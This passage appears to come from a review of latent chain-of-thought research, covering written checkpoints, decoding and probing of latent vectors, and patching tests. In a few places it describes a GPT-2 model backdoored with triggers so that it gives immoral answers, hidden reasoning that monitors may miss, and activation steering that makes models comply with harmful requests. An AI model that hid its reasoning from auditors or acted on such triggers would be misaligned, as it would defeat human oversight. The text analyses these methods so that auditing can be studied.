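| Semantic | 38.9%, 29.6% | 28.5%, 27.5% | 83.6%, 86.0% | 32.9%, 30.8% |
| Contextual | 39.0%, 37.4% | 35.2%, 37.0% | 91.4%, 92.6% | 70.0%, 70.5% |
| Contextual, aligned | 37.1%, 38.3% | 40.3%, 35.5% | 79.8%, 81.6% | 76.3%, 80.8% |
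| Mixed | 40.3%, 29.3% | 34.9%, 33.6% | 83.8%, 85.4% | 67.1%, 52.4% |
| Ordinary written CoT | 43.4% | 35.7% | 77.5% | 84.3% |

Text mode did better on GSM8K with three of the four kinds of vector, and continuous mode did slightly better on ProsQA with all four. Text helped the mixed version most, by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 14.7 on Blocksworld. That model learned to read one kind of vector and produce another, so text probably helps by converting its output into a form it can read. The semantic version reads and produces the same kind, so its gain of 9.3 points on GSM8K is better evidence that text helps prevent arithmetic errors. With the two contextual versions, the modes are within two points of each other on GSM8K, and neither is consistently ahead.

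Small differences in these results mean little because Hwang and colleagues report the best test score among the saved training snapshots. They put text's advantage in mathematics at 0.7 points, although their best results in each mode differ by 2.0 points.

On Blocksworld, where a solution has about nine steps, text mode needed 83% more computation than continuous mode and only 11% less than ordinary CoT. Ordinary CoT took 58.69 billion operations per problem, text mode 52.26 billion and continuous mode 28.57 billion. Hwang and colleagues don't report text mode's computation for the other tasks, and they warn that on short solutions the repeated decoding and encoding can cancel the saving. Across all four tasks, continuous mode with aligned vectors used 30% to 62% less computation than ordinary CoT.

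### Exact strings for tools and other agents

A tool receives only the model's call. A calculator needs the characters "12 × 7" and can't use a vector near their embedding. Exactness matters even more for file names. The vectors for "report_v2" and "report_v3" may be close together because the names mean almost the same thing, but they refer to different files.

In *Continuous Interaction Diffusion*, Cao (2026) proposes a design for diffusion language models like DiffusionGemma that keeps such strings exact while the rest of the reasoning stays latent. The latent state consists of cells, each combining a vector with labelled fields. One field holds what Cao calls symbolic anchors, such as tool names, file paths, numbers and identifiers. Others record the cell's role (such as a hypothesis or an information need), its links to sources, its uncertainty and how open it is to revision. The vector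 can change from round to round while the anchors keep their exact values.

Cao's example is a user who wants to compare the latency of two systems:

1. A cell comes to represent the need for the first system's latency, before the model has written any request.
2. The surrounding software matches this need to a documentation source and starts reading, while the model continues with the parts of its draft that don't depend on the number.
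3. The document gives a latency of 37 ms. The software stores the number with its source and version, and can place it in a channel that the model can read but not overwrite.
4. Cells that assumed a lower latency reopen, and the model revises the sentences that depended on them.

Cao's paper contains no experiments and makes no performance claims. Cao does describe a test that would compare the typed cells with plain text and with an unlabelled latent state, and explains what would count against the design, such as the software being unable to reliably detect a need before the model would have written a call. Cao cites earlier work in which researchers could read a model's choice of tool from its activations before it wrote the call. Reading the call's arguments, such as a path or a search query, is harder and remains an open problem.

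Cao's proposal covers only tools that read information, because tools that change something need authorisation and a way to undo mistakes. An auditor would most want to see calls to the excluded tools in writing before they run. Even for lookups, the design would start some requests before any written call exists, so the auditor would have to rely on the labelled fields.

The same division between exact and approximate content appears in messages between models. In *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), several agents, all copies of one language model, debate a question over two rounds. Each agent sends the others six latent vectors that represent its reasoning and a short answer in words. The table shows results for three agents based on Llama-3.2-1B, averaged over eight question sets.

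| What the agents exchange | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, with a model trained for it | 58.4% | 505 |
| Vectors and text (HyLaT) | 57.8% | 72 |
| Vectors only before the final round, with a model trained for it | 56.2% | 57 |
| Text only, with the HyLaT model | 56.9% | 639 |
| Vectors only before the final round, with the HyLaT model | 50.3% | 56 |

The short written answers in HyLaT's messages seem to add a little accuracy for 15 more tokens. HyLaT scores 1.7 points higher than a model trained without text. Mou and colleagues emphasise the 7.5-point drop in the last row, but that drop comes from removing the text from a model trained to use it. The written answers also let HyLaT agents work with agents that communicate only in words, which agents that exchange only vectors can't do.

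A reader of a HyLaT debate can see each agent's answer in each round. But if an agent changes its answer from B to A, the reason may be in the vectors, which Mou and colleagues acknowledge remain opaque.

### Rounding away small errors

Checkpoints could correct errors because a vector can be slightly wrong, while a written number is either right or wrong. Suppose a model starts with 3 and doubles it five times, and each step adds an error of 0.1.

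| Step | Correct value | Without rounding | Rounded after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.1 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 12.3 | 12 |
| 3 | 24 | 24.7 | 24 |
| 4 | 48 | 49.5 | 48 |
| 5 | 96 | 99.1 | 96 |

Rounding after each doubling stops earlier errors from doubling too, so every step starts from a clean value. Picking the most likely token removes small deviations in a hidden state in the same way, because they don't change which token is most likely, and the next step starts from that token's ordinary embedding.

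*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calls this a discretization reset and analyses what happens without it. After M latent steps, the expected squared error grows with the factor

(1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²),

where L measures how much a step can magnify a difference in its input. If L is 1.1, the factor is 27 after 10 steps and about 65,600 after 50. The typical error is the square root of this, so it grows to about 5 times the error of a single step, and then to 256 times. If L is 0.9, the factor never exceeds 5.3 and the typical error levels off at 2.3 times that of one step. The case for frequent checkpoints therefore depends on whether a model's latent steps magnify errors, which the formula can't settle.

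Rounding also makes large errors worse. If an error of 0.6 turns the 12 into 12.6, rounding gives 13 and the chain ends at 104. Without rounding it would have ended at 100.8, which is closer to 96. Rounding can change abruptly from helpful to harmful as errors grow. Suppose a running total has 50 steps that neither magnify nor shrink earlier errors, and each step adds a normally distributed error. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the unrounded total is off by more than 0.5 in about 48% of runs, while rounding at every step produces a wrong number in about 3 runs out of 100,000. With a standard deviation of 0.25, rounding produces a wrong number in about 90% of runs. A written mistake such as "6 × 2 = 13" is at least easier to find than a 12.6 somewhere in a vector.

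Several experiments support the basic argument. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) compares two recurrent models trained with step-by-step supervision on an algorithmic task. One converts its latent state into discrete symbols between iterations and the other doesn't. The continuous model's accuracy slowly declines on inputs larger than those in training, which need more iterations. Another version of the discrete model is trained on deliberately corrupted states so that it learns to repair errors. This works only with more layers in each iteration, presumably because the model must find and fix an old mistake before taking the next step.

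Other researchers added random noise to the vectors of trained models. Hwang and colleagues found that text mode withstood noise better than continuous mode, and that noise did more damage on GSM8K than on CommonsenseQA. Zhou and colleagues found that VITAL, which writes some tokens between its latent steps, withstood noise better than Coconut on GSM8K. Random noise is a stand-in for the errors models make themselves, which may push in one consistent direction or be large enough to change the token.

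HyLaT's accuracy was stable when Mou and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 to its latent vectors. They credit the text channel, which carries the answers intact. That may be right, but accuracy would also be stable if the model hardly used the vectors.

In most hybrids, rounding also removes noise from only part of the next step's input, because the earlier latent vectors stay in the context. Only a bottleneck, such as Hwang and colleagues' text mode, removes the old noise completely.

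### What rounding discards

The main objection to frequent checkpoints is that rounding removes useful uncertainty along with noise. If a model gives one route a probability of 55% and another 45%, writing down the first drops the second, and the model has to backtrack if the first is a dead end. Hao and colleagues argued that a vector can keep both. Two theoretical papers develop this point. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) study why continuous reasoning does better than discrete tokens at deciding whether a path connects one node of a graph to another. In *Continuous Chain of Thought*, Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues show how continuous tokens let a model follow several discrete lines of reasoning in parallel. These results concern what a model can represent, but Aswal and colleagues' experiments with Coconut suggest that a trained model may not use that ability.

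*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* argues that continuous states help exploration but hurt exact calculation, which favours a switching rule like DyLaR's. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports its best results from training a model with continuous tokens and then running it with ordinary discrete ones, which suggests another way to combine continuous and written reasoning. If this holds more widely, a developer could gain from continuous reasoning in training and still deploy a model that writes out all its reasoning.

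*JEPA-Reasoner* (2025) makes the opposite argument about errors. When a model samples its tokens, it sometimes picks a bad one, and everything afterwards builds on it. The paper therefore separates reasoning from writing. A Reasoner computes each latent state only from the previous one, and a Talker turns the states into text. The Talker's output never returns to the Reasoner, so a badly chosen word can't affect the reasoning. However, the proof covers only errors in the text. A mistake in a latent state still passes to the next one, and no rounding step removes it.

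This design also removes any control that checkpoints might provide. If the Talker writes "84" and an auditor changes it to "89", the Reasoner continues exactly as before. The text may describe the reasoning accurately, but the design prevents it from affecting that reasoning.

### What an auditor can do with a checkpoint

| Use | What it requires | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Log the checkpoint | A discrete output | Follows from discreteness, so it needs no experiment |
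| Replay the run from the log | Text that determines the model's state, or the means to recompute the vectors | Wang and colleagues' small test on the full-bandwidth transformer |
| Edit the checkpoint and rerun | A model that relies on the checkpoint | A test on image-derived codes, but none on LaTER's or HyLaT's text |
| Verify a single step | A step that states enough to check | Individual examples, but no measured detection rate in these studies |
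| Trace a value to its source | Labels that link values to sources | Proposed by Cao, untested |

Whether a run can be replayed depends on which steps are random. LaTER's latent phase involves no sampling, so an auditor with the weights and the prompt can recompute the vectors, apart from small numerical differences, and then run the logged text through the model. With HyLaT, the auditor must do this for every agent in the debate. In Hwang and colleagues' text mode, the question and the written sentences are enough to restart from any step.

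Editing is the most informative use because it shows whether the model depends on what it wrote. *CALR* (2026) includes such a test of Discrete Latent Reasoning, a system that turns images of written solutions into codes. Chang and colleagues, who built the system, claim that the codes act as anchors and reduce the accumulation of errors. *CALR* tests the version that has had only supervised training. Its accuracy was about 53% with its own codes, with codes from a different question, and with constant codes. Random codes gave 52%, and deleting the codes gave 51%. This version evidently worked from the question and ignored its codes, so the codes can't have been correcting its errors. Chang and colleagues' later reinforcement learning may make the model rely on the codes more, but the test does not cover that stage.

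An auditor can verify a step only if it makes a claim that can be true or false on its own. Zhou and colleagues found that numbers make up a much larger share of what VITAL writes than of ordinary CoT, and a program can check numbers easily. However, a calculator can confirm "84 − 19 = 65" but not a bare "65". A step can also be correct without being the one the model used, so a record of correct steps may still mislead an auditor about how the model reached its answer. A program that checked only the arithmetic in LaTER's Sudoku solution would have missed the error, because the numbers multiply correctly but the sentence explaining which numbers to multiply is wrong.

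## Reading the latent steps: decoding and probing studies

If people could read latent vectors directly, a hybrid model might not need to write anything down. An auditor could run a decoder on the vector behind "84 − 19" and get 65 without the model writing it. Researchers have had some success at this, mostly with small models. Some tools can add information that was never in the vector, so the strength of the evidence depends on the tool.

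### Three kinds of reader

Vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens, decodes a latent vector as if the model were about to write a token from it. It normalises the vector z, multiplies it by the output matrix W and lists the tokens with the highest probability in softmax(W · norm(z)). Coconut feeds back its final-layer hidden state, so the list shows what the model would have written at that point. The method needs no training, so it can't learn to solve the problem itself. However, it shows only single tokens and misses anything the model stores in directions that don't line up with its vocabulary.

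A linear probe is a small classifier trained on labelled vectors. To predict a yes-or-no property of a vector z, it computes σ(w · z + b), where w and b are learned during training and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. A probe can find a property that no single token names, such as whether a model is planning something harmful. But someone has to supply the labels, and the probe will use any difference between the two labelled groups. If every vector labelled "multiplication" came from a question about boxes, the probe might learn to detect boxes instead.

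A trained decoder is a language model that receives a vector and writes a sentence. Its output is the easiest to read but also the easiest to misinterpret. For example, if a vector contains only "12 boxes, 7 pens in each", a decoder trained on arithmetic solutions could do the multiplication itself and write "12 × 7 = 84", even if the model under study had not yet worked it out.

The contextual vectors of Hwang and colleagues encode the question and the earlier steps, not the step that the decoder writes. The encoder and decoder together still solved 42.0% of GSM8K, almost as much as ordinary written CoT, but a correct sentence does not show which of the two did the reasoning. Semantic vectors avoid this ambiguity because they encode the sentence itself, and the decoder reproduced 98.5% of unseen GSM8K steps from them word for word. The same caution about decoded sentences applies to the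 output of SentenceLens, a tool Hwang and colleagues built to turn a model's intermediate states into sentences.

### Do the models need their latent steps?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) report the most thorough test of vocabulary projection in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, each with six latent steps. The tasks were grade-school arithmetic and two logic tests with invented categories, ProsQA and PrOntoQA. Before reading any latent vectors, they checked whether the models' answers depended on them.

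The first experiment ended the latent phase early and forced an answer. The table shows how much of its reasoning each model needed, on average, before further steps stopped changing the answer.

| Task and base model | Written CoT | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, GPT-2 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.2-1B | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| ProsQA, GPT-2 | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
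| ProsQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On PrOntoQA, the latent models needed less than 1% of their steps. The test may have an easy shortcut. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that a solver can get every problem right by always moving to the category with the most onward links, which mostly means counting mentions.

They then replaced each latent vector with the average vector for its position, which removes everything specific to the question. Accuracy on the two logic tests changed by at most 0.2 points. On arithmetic with GPT-2, it fell by 26.0 points for Coconut and 31.5 for CODI. With Llama, it fell by only 5.8 points for Coconut but 25.0 for CODI.

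Finally, they trained models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning or after latent reasoning, so that all three modes shared the same training. On ProsQA, Coconut did equally well whether it answered immediately or used its latent steps. Even on arithmetic, latent reasoning ranged from 2.4 points worse than an immediate answer to 5.9 points better, while written reasoning beat latent reasoning by 3.5 to 29.3 points. A model trained only for latent reasoning may therefore depend on its latent vectors for arithmetic even though a model with slightly different training would do almost as well without them.

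These results also weaken Hao and colleagues' evidence for breadth-first search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that Coconut's early latent vectors on ProsQA favour the category that the model gives as its final answer, so the model seems to settle on an answer early instead of searching. They add that small models trained from scratch to reason in vectors do appear to search in parallel, which suggests that the usual method of adapting an existing language model may prevent this.

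### Recovering arithmetic from the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe limited the reading tests to the arithmetic models, since only those models needed their latent steps. They projected each latent vector to its ten most likely tokens and looked for the numbers in a reference solution. The search starts at the answer and works backwards, and each number must appear after the numbers that produce it.

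In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the model must work out how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take her. The reference solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, 3 and 10 were among the top three tokens at one latent position, and 30 was the top token at the next. Later, 5 and 8 appeared just before 40, followed by 70. This model stored the calculation much as a person would write it, although its training did not require that.

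| What counts as finding a solution, for correct answers | Coconut, GPT-2 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid solution, with every number in the projections | 65% | 8% to 17% |
| Any valid solution, with the question's numbers also allowed | 93% | 65% to 71% |

The 65% to 93% figure in the paper's summary comes from the more lenient test. On the pens problem, that test takes 12, 7, 19 and 5 from the question and 13 from the answer, so it has to find only 84 and 65 in the vectors. A correctly answered one-step problem can pass without using the vectors at all. The stricter test may be too strict for the Llama models and CODI, which tend to store results but not the numbers used to compute them, perhaps because they can get those from the question.

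Success fell steeply on longer problems. Under the lenient test, the GPT-2 Coconut model's success rate dropped from 99% on two-step solutions to 38% on five-step ones, and the GPT-2 CODI model's rate dropped from 85% to 20%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite similar work by Liang and Pan, in which CODI stored the intermediate values of short chains but not the middle ones of longer chains.

As a baseline, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the ten-token lists for solutions to five other problems with the same number of steps. At least one of these solutions turned up in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the lists don't match just any solution. This baseline is easy to beat, though, because another problem's numbers are unlikely to appear in the original question. A harder test would search for wrong calculations that use the question's own numbers, such as 12 × 19 for the pens.

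The search caused some of the failures. In one problem the model added three numbers at once, 36 + 46 + 40 = 122, while every listed solution used two separate additions. In another, the model seemed to represent 30% as "30", while the reference solution used 30/100. The ten-token limit also captures more of the probability for some models than for others. For three of the four models, the top ten tokens typically held at least 90% of the probability, but the Llama version of CODI needed 5,000 tokens to reach the same share.

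A model can answer wrongly even when its vectors contain a correct solution. The lenient search found a valid solution in 24% to 36% of the cases where the models answered wrongly. In one of these, Bailey gets $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends with $100, and the model has to work out how much she started with. The vectors contained the intermediate result, 40, and the right answer, 60, was among the top ten tokens at the end. But 140 ranked higher and the model wrote it, so an auditor without an answer key would find evidence for both answers.

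The Llama version of Coconut is a stronger warning that what an auditor reads in a model's latent steps may have little influence on its answer. The lenient search found a valid solution behind at least 65% of the model's correct answers, yet the model lost only 5.8 points when average vectors replaced its own.

### Reading without an answer key

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that works without a reference solution. For each latent vector, it takes the most likely whole number as the result of a step and lists calculations that could have produced it. It then changes numbers in the question and checks whether the decoded result changes as each calculation predicts.

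In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have one tenth of all the medals given out. One latent vector decodes as 17, which could come from 22 − 5 or from 5 + 22 − 10. When the question gives Izzy 6 fewer medals, the vector decodes as 16. This fits 22 − 6, whereas 6 + 22 − 10 would give 18. When the 10 is changed to 20 instead, the vector still decodes as 17, which also rules out 5 + 22 − 10.

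The method makes three such changes for each step. On a selected set of 460 problems, it found a complete chain of steps behind 93% of the GPT-2 Coconut model's correct answers when one change per step had to give the predicted result, 84% when two had to, and 67% when all three had to. The rate was up to 62 points lower for wrong answers, so failing to find a chain is a sign that the answer may be wrong. The Llama version of Coconut scored up to 49 points lower than the GPT-2 version, while CODI's results changed by no more than 8 points between the two base models.

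This is better evidence than a plain projection because it ties each vector to a particular calculation. But it comes from changing the question rather than the vector, so it doesn't show that later steps use the decoded result. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that later steps use it, though they cite another group's experiments that support this for CODI.

### Mapping latent vectors to written steps

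Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, studied larger models, with Coconut and CODI versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They wanted to know whether a simple transformation could turn latent vectors into the states a model reaches when it reasons in words. They used 1,000 problems from the GSM8K training set and proceeded as follows:

1. They ran a model over the written solution and saved the top hidden state at the end of each step.
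2. They averaged a few neighbouring latent vectors that, by a rule of thumb, belonged to the same step.
3. They trained a linear map to turn each average into the matching saved state.

Chang and colleagues scored the map by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The map scored 0.61 higher than leaving the latent vectors unchanged. They describe this as reconstructing the written steps, but the map produces hidden states rather than words. The baseline is also weak. The states at the ends of written steps may resemble one another whatever the steps contain, so a map that always produced their average might also score well. With vocabulary projection instead of the map, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time.

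Another of their tests has a similar weakness. They trained a small network to score the states between the question and the answer so that each scored lower than the one before. It succeeded on 99.0% of the chains, which they interpret as a steady descent towards the solution. But the network could get the same result by recognising each state's position in the chain, so its success isn't evidence about the reasoning.

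They also edited or removed the latent vectors and measured how often the answer changed.

| Change | Answers that changed | Change in log-probability of the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Turn an early vector towards an answer | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Move an early vector to make the target answer likelier | 24.1% | +1.02 |
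| Swap in another problem's latent vectors | 2.5% | −0.05 |
| Swap in another problem's written reasoning | 95.0% | −4.51 |

A change of −0.15 multiplies the probability of the target answer by about 0.86, and a change of +1.02 multiplies it by about 2.8. Editing a single vector can therefore influence the answer, but almost 90% of answers stayed the same when all the vectors were removed. Chang and colleagues call the early vectors "causal hubs", but the first two rows give little support to this description. Keeping the first vector prevented only 2.0 of the 10.7 points of change, close to the 1.8 points expected if all six vectors mattered equally.

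The last two rows are the most relevant to the value of checkpoints. Replacing the written reasoning changed nearly every answer, while replacing the latent vectors changed one in 40. Chang and colleagues instead emphasise the direction of the shifts. The latent swap moved the model towards the other problem's answer 48.3% of the time, compared with 30.0% for the written swap, and they conclude that latent vectors transfer a plan better than text does. But since the latent swap changed so few answers, most of the shifts it caused must have been too small to change the answer.

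Finally, they tested whether their findings could improve the models. One edit, for example, pushes the last two latent vectors towards the state that the linear map predicts. On GSM8K, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 50.4% to 51.9% with Coconut and from 62.1% to 63.5% with CODI. They tried five edits on three models and four benchmarks, and every result improved, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

The consistency of the gains is more impressive than their size, since 1.5 points on GSM8K is about 20 problems. However, Chang and colleagues did not test random edits of the same size, so the gains may not depend on what the vectors mean. The accuracies from their tuning runs on Qwen3-8B are also identical to the test results they report, so they may not have kept the tuning and test problems apart. One of the five edits moves a vector toward the "correct answer", which a user would not have.

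### Looking for harmful reasoning

Researchers studying arithmetic know what to look for in the latent steps. An auditor who suspects a hidden motive usually doesn't, but a probe might help. Ramjee's GPT-2 model gave benign answers while its training pushed its latent steps towards harmful reasoning. Ramjee tested whether a probe could detect the difference.

Ramjee trained the model to respond to two trigger tokens, using MoralChain, a set of 12,000 social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. The arming trigger is paired with immoral reasoning, and the release trigger lets that reasoning affect the answer.

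| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning used in training | Moral answers in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming only | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Release only | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with the true labels about 92% of the time, so the first three rows are effectively the same.

Ramjee trained a probe to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger. He then tested it on prompts with only the arming trigger and prompts with no trigger, to which the model's answers are almost equally benign. The probe was right 89.4% of the time at the first latent vector. Its accuracy fell at every step, reaching 58.3% at the sixth, compared with 50% for guessing. Ramjee concludes that the model plans something harmful early and then suppresses it, and that monitors should concentrate on the early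 steps.

A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to recognise the arming trigger, which separates the two groups in both the probe's training and its test. The trigger's trace would probably be strongest in the first latent vector, right after the prompt, and then fade. Ramjee's design prevents the probe from relying on the release trigger, but not on the arming trigger. The model may not even reason immorally when it sees the arming trigger alone, since it could have learned only that the two triggers together call for an immoral answer.

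To settle part of this, Ramjee could train a control model on data in which the arming trigger appears equally often but always with moral reasoning. If a probe trained the same way still separated the prompts in that model, it would be detecting the trigger. The method also depends on labels, which are easy to get when there is a trigger. With a deployed model, an auditor would first need examples in which the model was known to be hiding something.

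### Training vectors to be readable

Developers could also train the latent steps so that people can read them. During training, SIM-CoT adds a decoder that ties each latent step to the written step it stands for. On the pens problem, the first latent vector would have to contain enough information for the decoder to write "12 × 7 = 84".

*Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-CoT as a remedy for a training problem in which latent vectors become too similar as their number grows. An auditor could keep SIM-CoT's decoder after training and use it to read the latent vectors. But the extra training rewards a vector for containing an intermediate result such as "84", not for passing it to the next step, so the model could store a readable copy of the result and do its actual reasoning elsewhere.

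LaDiR, another latent reasoning system, reasons in blocks of vectors that a decoder can turn back into text. The blocks are similar to Hwang and colleagues' semantic vectors, which show that making vectors readable can lower accuracy. Those vectors reproduced Blocksworld steps perfectly, but a model that reasoned in them without writing solved fewer than half as many problems as one that used contextual vectors. When the encoder and decoder worked together step by step, pulling the contextual vectors towards the semantic ones raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 33.8% to 35.1% but lowered it on ProsQA from 80.2% to 75.3%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a model does better on ProsQA if it keeps track of several possibilities, which is harder when each vector has to match one sentence.

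Duraipandian and colleagues studied what SIM-CoT does to the path that the latent vectors take. They ran GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI on 8,792 GSM8K problems and measured the distance between successive vectors. One of their measures is

λ = log(length of this move / length of the previous move).

If the vector moves 2 units and then 1, λ is −0.69, and the negative value means the path is settling. A positive value means the moves are getting longer. CODI's values were negative on average, while Coconut's rose sharply above zero in the middle of the chain. With SIM-CoT, CODI settled faster and Coconut's spike disappeared.

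Duraipandian and colleagues suggest that the spike is Coconut exploring several routes, but admit they would need causal tests to confirm it. A long move shows only that the vector changed a lot. In their two-dimensional plots, the paths to correct and incorrect answers mostly overlapped. Their account of CODI is also inconsistent, because the discussion links correct answers to shorter paths while their measurements show slightly longer ones. The method may help developers spot unstable training, but auditors can't use it to determine what the model is reasoning about.

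### Reading the drafts of a diffusion model

DiffusionGemma is a useful comparison because it is much larger, with 26 billion parameters, and performs ordinary tasks. Engels and colleagues could connect more than 85% of the likely tokens in its drafts to the final text, even in the earliest rounds.

Reading the drafts in order can show how the model reached its answer. Engels and colleagues asked a model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and had it put the answer before the reasoning. The model first wrote 9. Over the next three rounds, it filled in the reasoning below and corrected the answer to 8, a change that the finished text doesn't show.

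In another example, the model had to continue a sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". It first wrote the 3, worked out the following terms, and then replaced the 3 with "Gold". The intermediate drafts therefore show a number that the model seems to have used but that the finished text leaves out. Engels and colleagues consider the digit necessary for the later terms, though they inferred this from watching the drafts and did not remove the digit to check.

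The drafts can also be hard to reconstruct, because lists of likely tokens show the alternatives at each position but not which of them belong together. Early in the square-numbers example, the model gave about equal probability to a one-digit and a two-digit answer. The two versions needed different spacing, so every later word appeared at two neighbouring positions. They were fairly easy to separate because they differed only in spacing, but two different plans would be much harder to separate.

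Engels and colleagues also tested how well another model could use DiffusionGemma's written output to infer facts about its behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced it. The results were similar to those for the matching conventional Gemma model, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter reasoning. This result is reassuring about the text, but DiffusionGemma writes long answers as a sequence of blocks, so much of its reasoning still passes through finished text.

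### Can reading replace writing?

The strongest argument for direct reading is that it works on models that weren't designed to be readable. Coconut and CODI stored intermediate results that a tool used on ordinary language models could find, and DiffusionGemma's drafts consist mostly of recognisable words. Readings can also be useful before anyone proves them faithful. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that written CoT isn't always faithful either, yet it has helped researchers catch models that cheat on their tasks. Some people on the forum LessWrong have argued that one latent vector for a whole thought may be easier to interpret than a long text. An auditor might then examine six vectors instead of several pages.

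Hwang and colleagues' semantic vectors support part of that argument, since one vector can hold a whole sentence. But those vectors were trained to hold only one sentence. A vector that a model develops for its own reasoning could contain several half-formed ideas, and a fluent decoder might decode only one of them. Newer tools that describe hidden states in sentences, such as natural language autoencoders, can describe ideas that single tokens can't express, but they might also leave out some of the ideas in a vector.

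Most of the evidence comes from tasks that suit the decoding methods. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say their method for decoding without an answer key requires separate steps, a small set of known operations, results that fit in one token, and values that can't be confused with one another. A question whose steps all end in "true" or "false" fails the last condition. Few of the tasks an auditor would worry about, such as writing software or negotiating a contract, meet any of these conditions.

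Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, which may be why their vectors resemble written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that vocabulary projection may work less well on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. They cite a study of Geiping and colleagues' recurrent-depth model in which projections became less meaningful as depth increased. If developers move away from training on written solutions, tools that work on today's small models could stop working as models become more capable.

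Written checkpoints could help researchers find out whether that is happening. When a hybrid model writes "84", the number serves as a label for the latent vectors just before it, even on tasks with no reference solution. Researchers could decode those vectors, then compare the result with the written number. A match wouldn't prove that the model used the number, but frequent mismatches would show that the decoder or the text is unreliable.

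## Changing the latent steps and watching the answer

Finding 84 in a latent vector does not show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the vector and check whether the answer changes as they predict.

Suppose a latent model solves the pens problem with three vectors, which seem to hold 84, 65 and 13. There are three common tests:

1. Ablation removes the information in a vector, by skipping the step or by overwriting the vector with zeros, random noise or an average taken over many problems. If the model needs the first vector, its answer should no longer be 13, though nobody can say what it will be instead.
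2. Activation patching overwrites a vector with one from another run. With 17 boxes instead of 12, the product is 119 and the answer is 20. If the first vector from that run goes into the original run and the model relies on it, the model will answer 20 even though the question still says 12 boxes.
3. Early answering stops the latent phase after one or two vectors and forces an answer. A model that works in order should not be able to answer 13 after the first vector.

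Patching tests the most specific prediction, so a positive result is hard to explain any other way. An ablation can also change the model's answer because such inputs did not appear in its training.

### Swapping and steering

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared Coconut with written CoT in four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. Zhang and colleagues then replaced each model's reasoning with its reasoning for a different question. For Coconut, this meant replacing five latent vectors.

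| Model | Written CoT: accuracy before and after | Written CoT: answers changed | Coconut: accuracy before and after | Coconut: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9%, 61.0% | 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7%, 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4%, 71.0% | 23.1% |

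MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and two of the models did no better than that when given the wrong written reasoning. They may have copied the letter that the other solution reached, but that would still mean they depended on the text. With Coconut, the swap changed some answers but hardly affected accuracy, so the vectors had some influence but apparently carried little that helped with the particular question.

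In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then steered the models by moving their hidden states just far enough for the probe to classify a harmful request as harmless. When they steered the written CoT, the two LLaMA models complied with 50.0% and 57.9% of harmful requests, and the other two models with about 12%. When they steered the latent vectors, compliance ranged from zero to 9.6%. A similar attempt to change the models' personality also worked much better through the written text.

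Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut's vectors are placeholders, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They trained these models on PrOntoQA, the logic test on which Dilgren and Wiegreffe's latent models needed less than 1% of their steps. They then tested the models on knowledge questions, harmful requests and questions about the models' opinions, none of which the models had learned to handle with latent vectors. In the steering test, a direction that separates harmful from harmless text may also mean something else for latent vectors, which lie far from the embeddings of ordinary tokens in Zhang and colleagues' own plots.

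They also argue that Coconut encourages shortcuts. They trained LLaMA 3 8B on a version of MMLU in which option C was correct 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after ordinary training. For HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, they added a passage related to the correct answer to each training question. This model scored nearly 100% when the test had such passages, 13% when it had none, and almost zero when the passages pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages stayed just above 60% in all three tests.

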